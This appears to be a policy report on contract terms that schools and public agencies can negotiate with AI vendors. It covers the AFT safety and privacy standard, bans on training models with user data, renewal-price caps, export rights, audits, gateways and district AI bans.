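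Anthropic's promises apply automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which relies on the union's announcement. But the version that Anthropic signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction includes a procedure for districts to request the protections, which would seem unnecessary if coverage were automatic. That procedure, the definitions and the opening of the training ban all match Microsoft's version. A careful district would ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the standard is now part of their contract.

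OpenAI was still negotiating in September, as Sparks reported, and the union had not announced an agreement with the company when Anthropic signed. Google is not a founding partner of the academy, and the union has not announced an agreement with it either.

### Where the AFT standard falls short

The standard treats telemetry separately from protected data. A company may use de-identified technical records "to make product improvements", but not to train generative models, profile users or infer their behaviour. It could fairly use a record showing that teachers often abandon a slow upload. Whether it could count requests for help with report cards is less clear, because the standard forbids using prompts for research or product development. A school that objected to the count would have the better argument, but a clearer definition of telemetry would have avoided the dispute.

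The safety exception has a similar weakness. It lets a company build safety functions into a broader model, and many assistants use the same model to write answers and to refuse harmful requests. If engineers train that model on pupils' chats to make it refuse more reliably, they also change the model that writes the answers. The standard allows this only "to the limited extent" that it improves a safety function, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the engineers had stayed within that limit.

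The standard covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general office, search and workplace software, even when a school buys it. Claude for Teachers should qualify, but the ordinary version of Microsoft 365 Copilot probably doesn't, so a school secretary who uses Copilot to summarise a disciplinary file may have no protection under the standard. A teacher who signed up for Claude individually may have none either, because the standard requires an agreement between the company and an educational institution.

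The standard, including its training ban, lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a company can withdraw on 60 days' notice. A district that has already added the terms to its contract should remain covered by them until that contract ends, but one that waits could lose the chance to add them.

The AFT emphasised in its announcement that districts could end agreements and seek damages. But the standard gives a district the remedies "available under its agreement", and Anthropic's ordinary terms cap liability at $100 for a free product. The right to ask a court to stop misuse is therefore more valuable than the right to damages.

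The academy is in an awkward position because it enforces the standard against the companies that fund it. Sparks puts the union's partnership with the three AI companies at $23 million over five years. The standard's wording is still strict, and the union had its own reasons to make it so, but a district should not assume that the academy will catch a breach.

Finally, the standard does not appear to limit what a company may charge when the free period ends. Its section on lock-in forbids barriers to moving data or services to another provider, which helps a school that wants to leave but does not protect one that wants to stay from a higher price.

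### OpenAI's agreement in 16 states

OpenAI has used the National Data Privacy Agreement for the free teacher version of ChatGPT. This standard contract comes from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include schools, states and software companies. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had signed privacy offers using the contract in 16 states, including Illinois, New York, Texas and Washington, with a separate agreement for California. Schools and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*.

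The system saves schools a lot of work. A vendor agrees terms with one district and also signs a general offer of the same terms, known as Exhibit E, which any other district in the state can accept without negotiating.

However, the consortium's current template, Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (November 2025), has no clause on AI or model training, as EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard* notes. Schools have to rely on its general rule that the vendor may use student data only to provide the service or as the district instructs. The template also lets the vendor use de-identified data for "research, development, and improvement" of its educational products, even after the contract ends. A company could argue that this includes training a tutoring model on de-identified essays.

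OpenAI's separate terms for teachers ban training on their content, but the template overrides conflicting agreements about student data. This leaves the same room for dispute as OpenAI's own privacy agreement. OpenAI's signed offers may also differ from the template. Any changes must appear in an attachment, Exhibit H, which a district should read first.

The template requires deletion within 60 days of a request or of the end of the contract, which is stricter than the AFT standard. It is much weaker on AI training, but a school can fix that by adding one sentence. A district in Delta County, Colorado, did this by adding a ban on training AI with student data to its agreement with a reading-assessment company (Wilson Language Training, *Student Data Privacy Agreement*, 2026).

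A district that wants to add a training ban would help its neighbours most by taking it to the state's alliance of schools. Under the rules in the Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a vendor can offer other districts a change that the alliance has approved or lets districts approve. If a district negotiates any other change, the vendor has to sign a separate agreement with every other district that wants it.

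### Federal terms and Tillipman's proposals

The White House budget office has already told federal agencies to forbid training on their non-public data without their consent. GSA's draft clause on portability and lock-in gives an agency rights against a vendor only once it is in a contract. Before placing an order, an official should check the order's documents for these protections and add any that are missing.

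Jessica Tillipman's proposals deal with cost and dependence instead of training. She wants agencies to settle renewal prices, limit pilots, track how dependent they are becoming, and disclose the terms.

A limited pilot can make it much cheaper to leave an AI tool. Suppose an agency has 50,000 employees and moving each one to another assistant costs $120. If everyone gets access at once, leaving costs $6 million. If 500 people try the assistant first, leaving costs $60,000, and the agency can still learn whether the tool is useful.

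To track dependence, the agency could record how many people use the assistant each week, how many custom assistants they have built, and which other systems connect to it. A rise in weekly users might only mean the product is good. If staff have also built 2,000 custom assistants that nobody has tried to move, the agency has more reason to worry.

### Nine terms for a contract

The table gives model wording for nine terms. The first three limit what the vendor can learn, the next three limit the cost of staying or leaving, and the last three help the buyer check whether the vendor has kept its word and protect the buyer if the vendor is sold. A buyer's lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

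| Term | Model wording | Who already has something similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | The vendor will not use our content, or anything made from it, to train, test or improve an AI model. This includes de-identified content and continues after the contract ends. The only exception is for tools that detect harm. | Districts with the AFT standard in their contracts; Delta County, in a shorter form |
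| 2. Telemetry | The vendor may use technical records only to run, secure and repair the service we use. Labels it makes by reading our content count as our content. | Dutch schools and universities, which limited Google's use of such records |
| 3. Research | The vendor will not study our content, or link it to exam results, unless we sign a separate agreement that names the question, the data and everyone who will receive it. | Districts with the AFT standard, which bans research on their data |
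| 4. Changes of terms | A change that reduces our rights or raises our costs takes effect only when we agree to it in writing. Continued use is not agreement. | Public school districts with Claude, but only until renewal |
| 5. Renewal price | We may renew for two years at no more than a stated price per user, with a monthly limit on the total bill. If we do nothing, the service ends and we owe nothing. | Federal agencies have a fixed discount, but not a fixed price |
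| 6. Exit | We may export our files, chats, saved memory and custom assistants free at any time. After we give notice, the service continues on the same terms for 90 days. The vendor deletes our data within 30 days of our confirming that the export works. | Districts with the AFT standard have free export |
| 7. Audit | Once a year, an independent auditor may inspect the records of what the vendor used for training. A senior officer will also confirm in writing that our content was not used. | Schools with Claude for Teachers may audit; the AFT's academy can request a signed statement |
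| 8. Publication | We may publish this contract, its prices and our total use. The vendor may remove only details that would weaken security. | California State University's contract with OpenAI is public |
| 9. Sale or failure | If the vendor is to be sold or to close the product, it will tell us at least 60 days before, or as soon as the law allows. We may leave and have our data deleted first. Any new owner must keep every promise in this contract. | None of the agreements above goes this far |

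### Limits on what the vendor learns

Training comes first because it is the hardest use to reverse. The annual statement in the seventh term is the cheapest way to check compliance, and an officer who signs a false one takes a personal risk. A district could also have staff enter a few invented sentences into the tool and test whether later models can complete them. Success would be strong evidence of training, but failure would prove little because models can't reproduce most of the passages they train on.

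Most buyers lose almost nothing by banning vendors from training on their users' data. The loss is greater when the vendor has little data about a group, such as dyslexic pupils who write in Estonian, because those pupils might get a better assistant if the vendor could train on their work. A ministry that wants that improvement can agree to a separate project, with the families' consent, and keep the general ban.

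The telemetry clause is meant to stop a vendor from reading a chat, labelling it "marking, Year 9, pupil with special needs" and treating the label as a technical record. The vendor can still use ordinary technical records, such as error codes and upload times, to fix faults.

A school can only partly check compliance with this clause. The vendor can supply a list of the records it collects, and the school's IT staff can compare the list with what their browsers send. They can't see labels that the vendor makes on its own computers, so an auditor would have to look for those. The clause may also slow new features, as Danish municipalities warned when their regulator restricted Google's use of pupils' data. The model wording is stricter on this point than the Dutch agreement, which let Google use the records to add functions to services that schools already used. A buyer that values new features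 could accept the Dutch version.

A research clause matters most where a school system holds exam results, as in Estonia's trial with OpenAI. A school system may well want to join such a trial, and the clause lets it do so on terms it has reviewed. The system should keep the list that links codes to pupils and give researchers only the scores they need. It can check compliance by comparing the data it sent with the measures in the published results. If a paper reports attendance data that the system never agreed to share, that points to a breach of the clause.

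Some useful studies won't happen as a result. A vendor can count messages from 300,000 teachers overnight, but it may not bother if it first has to sign agreements with 100 districts. The state alliances could reduce that work by approving one research agreement for all their members.

### The cost of staying and leaving

Public schools that use Claude now have some protection against a reversal like Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), a change that affects a school's rights, raises the price or makes the service less secure can't take effect during the current order without the school's written agreement. But if the school renews, the addendum treats it as having accepted all such changes.

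A free account may not come with an order that has start and end dates, so it may be unclear what the protection applies to. A district should ask for a written, dated order even if the price is zero. It should also keep a dated copy of every document the contract refers to, so that a lawyer can quickly compare the old and new versions.

Requiring written agreement to changes in the terms also has drawbacks for the buyer. Someone has to read each proposed change, and a vendor that can't change the terms of a free service may end it instead.

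A vendor is unlikely to accept a very low cap on the renewal price. In the earlier example, with a serving cost of $8 a month and 60% of users renewing for two years, the vendor would have to charge about $14.67 a month to recover the cost of the free year. A cap of $15 would let it break even and still rule out a price of $30. The buyer could still pay less than $15 if a rival charges $8.

A price per user is not enough when vendors charge by use, because the bill rises with the number of tasks. The monthly limit caps the bill, and the finance office can check it against the invoices. Similarly, Anthropic keeps charges for extra use turned off in school districts' free Claude accounts unless an administrator turns them on. A limit can cut staff off late in a busy month, so an agency that uses an assistant for urgent work should decide in advance who may raise it.

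An exit clause is hard to rely on until somebody has tested it. Once a year, the buyer could move ten people's projects to another assistant and time the work. If each person needs two hours at $60 an hour, the test costs $1,200. The AFT standard's checklist includes testing export before the academy starts using a product, which is a good practice for districts too.

Deadlines for returning and deleting data can also conflict. Anthropic's data agreement gives it up to 30 days after a contract ends to return a school's data, if the school asks, and to delete its own copies. The AFT standard gives schools at least 30 days to export their data before deletion. A school that has both documents should request its export before the contract ends and ask Anthropic not to delete anything until someone has opened the exported files. Keeping the old service running for 90 days will cost money if the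 free period is over, but it gives staff a school term to move to a new one.

### Audits, publication and the vendor's future

Most vendors offer certificates when a customer asks for an audit. The AFT standard requires several, including SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's controls) and ISO 42001 (which covers the management of AI systems). Microsoft does not yet have ISO 42001 and aims to get it by the end of 2027. These certificates are useful evidence about security, but a company could hold all of them and still put a school's essays into a training set by mistake.

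To find such a mistake, an auditor would have to see a training run's list of data sources and check that it excludes the school's accounts. Anthropic's data agreement lets a school or its chosen auditor examine the company's controls once a year, but the two sides must first agree on the scope, so a school should make sure the contract names training records. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction requires a log of everyone the vendor gives access to schools' data, with the date and time. An auditor could use the log to see whether anyone from a training team had opened the files.

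The school usually pays for the audit. If one costs $50,000, a district with 1,000 teachers would pay $50 per teacher, more than half the annual cost of running the assistant in the earlier example. If 100 districts of that size shared the audit, each would pay $500, or 50 cents per teacher. The contract should let customers appoint a joint auditor and share the findings.

Publishing a contract helps other buyers as much as the one that signs it. The news site CalMatters hosts the contract between California State University and OpenAI, so any college can read the terms the university obtained and ask for the same. The Student Data Privacy Consortium has members post their signed agreements to an online registry. Anthropic's addendum lets public schools disclose their contracts and prices where the law requires it, but they must notify the company first and help it if it contests the disclosure.

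Anyone can check whether this term has been met by looking for the contract online. Publishing the contract may cost the buyer part of its discount, because a vendor that gives one district a very low price will expect the next district to ask for the same price. A well-connected buyer therefore has a reason to prefer secrecy, while public buyers as a group have a reason to refuse it.

The consortium's template prohibits vendors from selling student data, but makes an exception for a change of control, such as an acquisition of the vendor. Some exception is unavoidable because the new owner can't run the service without the data. But a school may object to the new owner, as the Royal Free's patients might have when DeepMind's app moved to Google.

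A clause on the vendor's sale or failure costs the buyer very little, but it is the least reliable of the nine terms. A bankruptcy court may not enforce it in full, and a failing company may have nobody left to send notices or delete files. A school can protect itself better by exporting its work every term and storing the copy on its own systems. It should also ask for written confirmation of deletion while the vendor still has staff.

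A small district is unlikely to get all nine terms. If it has to choose, it should insist on the training ban, the rule on changes and the right to export, because a school with those three can usually leave before a bad surprise does much harm. A federal agency that already has a training ban should give more attention to the renewal price.

### Buying together

Vendors also have a reason to accept common terms. The United States has more than 13,000 school districts, and a company that negotiated with each of them would spend more on lawyers than many of the contracts are worth. A group of buyers can offer the company a single negotiation instead. Dutch schools and universities negotiated this way with Google in 2021 and got it to change its terms.

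The AFT's position is unusual because it doesn't buy the software. Its influence comes from its members, who decide whether to use an assistant and whether to recommend it. But the union can't sign for a district, so Microsoft's promises depend on thousands of districts opting in. Anthropic's automatic coverage is a better model for small schools, which are the least likely to hear that they can opt in.

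Buying together can also reduce competition if every member has to take the same product. A state could avoid this by negotiating one set of terms, inviting several vendors to sign it, and letting each district choose among those that sign.

### A gateway between staff and vendors

An institution can also make it easier to switch vendors by running a gateway, a program that connects its staff to several companies' models. A lecturer, for example, logs in with her university account and types a prompt on the university's chat page. The gateway checks which models she may use and how much of her budget is left, sends the prompt to the model she has chosen, and returns the answer. Her conversations can stay on the university's systems. If a vendor raises its price, the IT department routes prompts to another company's model, and she keeps the same chat page and saved chats.

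Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a gateway for six months with 300 users. It sent prompts to computers in the EU by default, and the university reported strong adoption, controlled spending and no privacy incidents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because with no incidents among 300 users, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 users over six months (at 95% confidence). At an institution with 50,000 users, that rate would mean 500 incidents.

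A gateway reduces the work of switching but doesn't eliminate it. When the State Department changed the model behind its internal chatbot, staff still had to move their custom assistants.

With a gateway, the exit clause matters less because the institution already holds the chats, and the renewal price matters less because the institution can switch to a rival by changing a setting. The training ban matters just as much, since the vendor still receives every prompt. The institution also has to pay for the models and employ staff to run the gateway. A university can do that, but a district with two IT staff would probably need its state to run one for it.

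Public alternatives further reduce dependence on the vendor. An agency or ministry that runs a downloadable model, such as Llama, keeps its prompts to itself, but it has to buy or rent the machines and update the model. This makes the most sense for sensitive work that doesn't need the best available model, such as sorting benefit claims by subject. Even a modest public service can help in negotiations, because the vendor knows the buyer has an alternative.

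### Refusal and delay in New York and Los Angeles

Some buyers have decided to wait. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, announced a one-year ban on students' use of AI shortly before Microsoft signed the AFT standard. According to Sparks, the ban covers elementary, middle and most high schools, but Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) mentions only elementary and middle schools. The same article reports that Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a moratorium for all students.

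The bans can't be the main reason Microsoft signed, because the union had already been negotiating for months when they took effect. They probably did make it more valuable for a company to show that its products were safe, and they give OpenAI and Google a reason to improve their offers before the two districts reconsider.

Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York affiliate, helped negotiate the standard and still supports the city's ban. He wants teachers with AI training to examine the products before pupils use them. Supporting both the standard and the ban is consistent, because a contract can keep a pupil's essay out of a training set without ensuring that the assistant teaches well.

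Pupils can still open consumer accounts on their phones during a ban, and a ban on pupils' use does not settle which accounts their teachers use. A district that bans AI for a year should therefore use that time to work on a contract for its teachers' AI tools, and tell families what the consumer terms allow. If it does neither, it will face the same offers in 12 months with no better terms.

### Whether strict terms would end the free offers

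A vendor can respond to a long list of demands by withdrawing its offer. Wealthy districts would then buy an assistant, and poor ones would go without or send their teachers back to consumer accounts. On this view, a school that can't afford $96 per teacher is better off accepting a free product on imperfect terms than losing it by demanding better ones.

The evidence so far on the data terms is against this. Anthropic accepted a training ban that covers de-identified data and lasts indefinitely, and Claude for Teachers is still free until July 2028. Microsoft accepted the same ban for every district that asks. If the companies had been counting on schools' data to pay for their products, we would expect them to have resisted these terms the most.

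The objection is stronger for a cap on the renewal price, because a vendor may be relying on later payments to cover the free year. But without a cap, a free year can cost the buyer more overall. In the earlier lock-in example, a buyer with a free first year paid $312 per user over three years, compared with $288 at the competitive price throughout. For 1,000 teachers, a contract capped at the competitive price would save $24,000.

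A poor district might still be unable to choose it, because that would take $96,000 in the first year. A state or charity could lend or grant the money, which would cost less than the premium the district would otherwise pay later. If nobody will, the district can take the free offer and limit its risk by exporting its work regularly and starting with a small group of users.

Strict terms may hurt small vendors more than poor schools. The AFT standard requires a company to hold or pursue several certificates, commission yearly security tests and fund an independent study of fairness. Microsoft can afford this, but a company with ten employees and a good reading app may not be able to. If districts refuse every product that doesn't meet the full standard, they could have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. They could instead require every vendor to accept the data terms, but ask for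 only the certificates that each product's risk justifies. A spelling app with no pupil accounts would then need less paperwork than an assistant that reads pupils' support plans.
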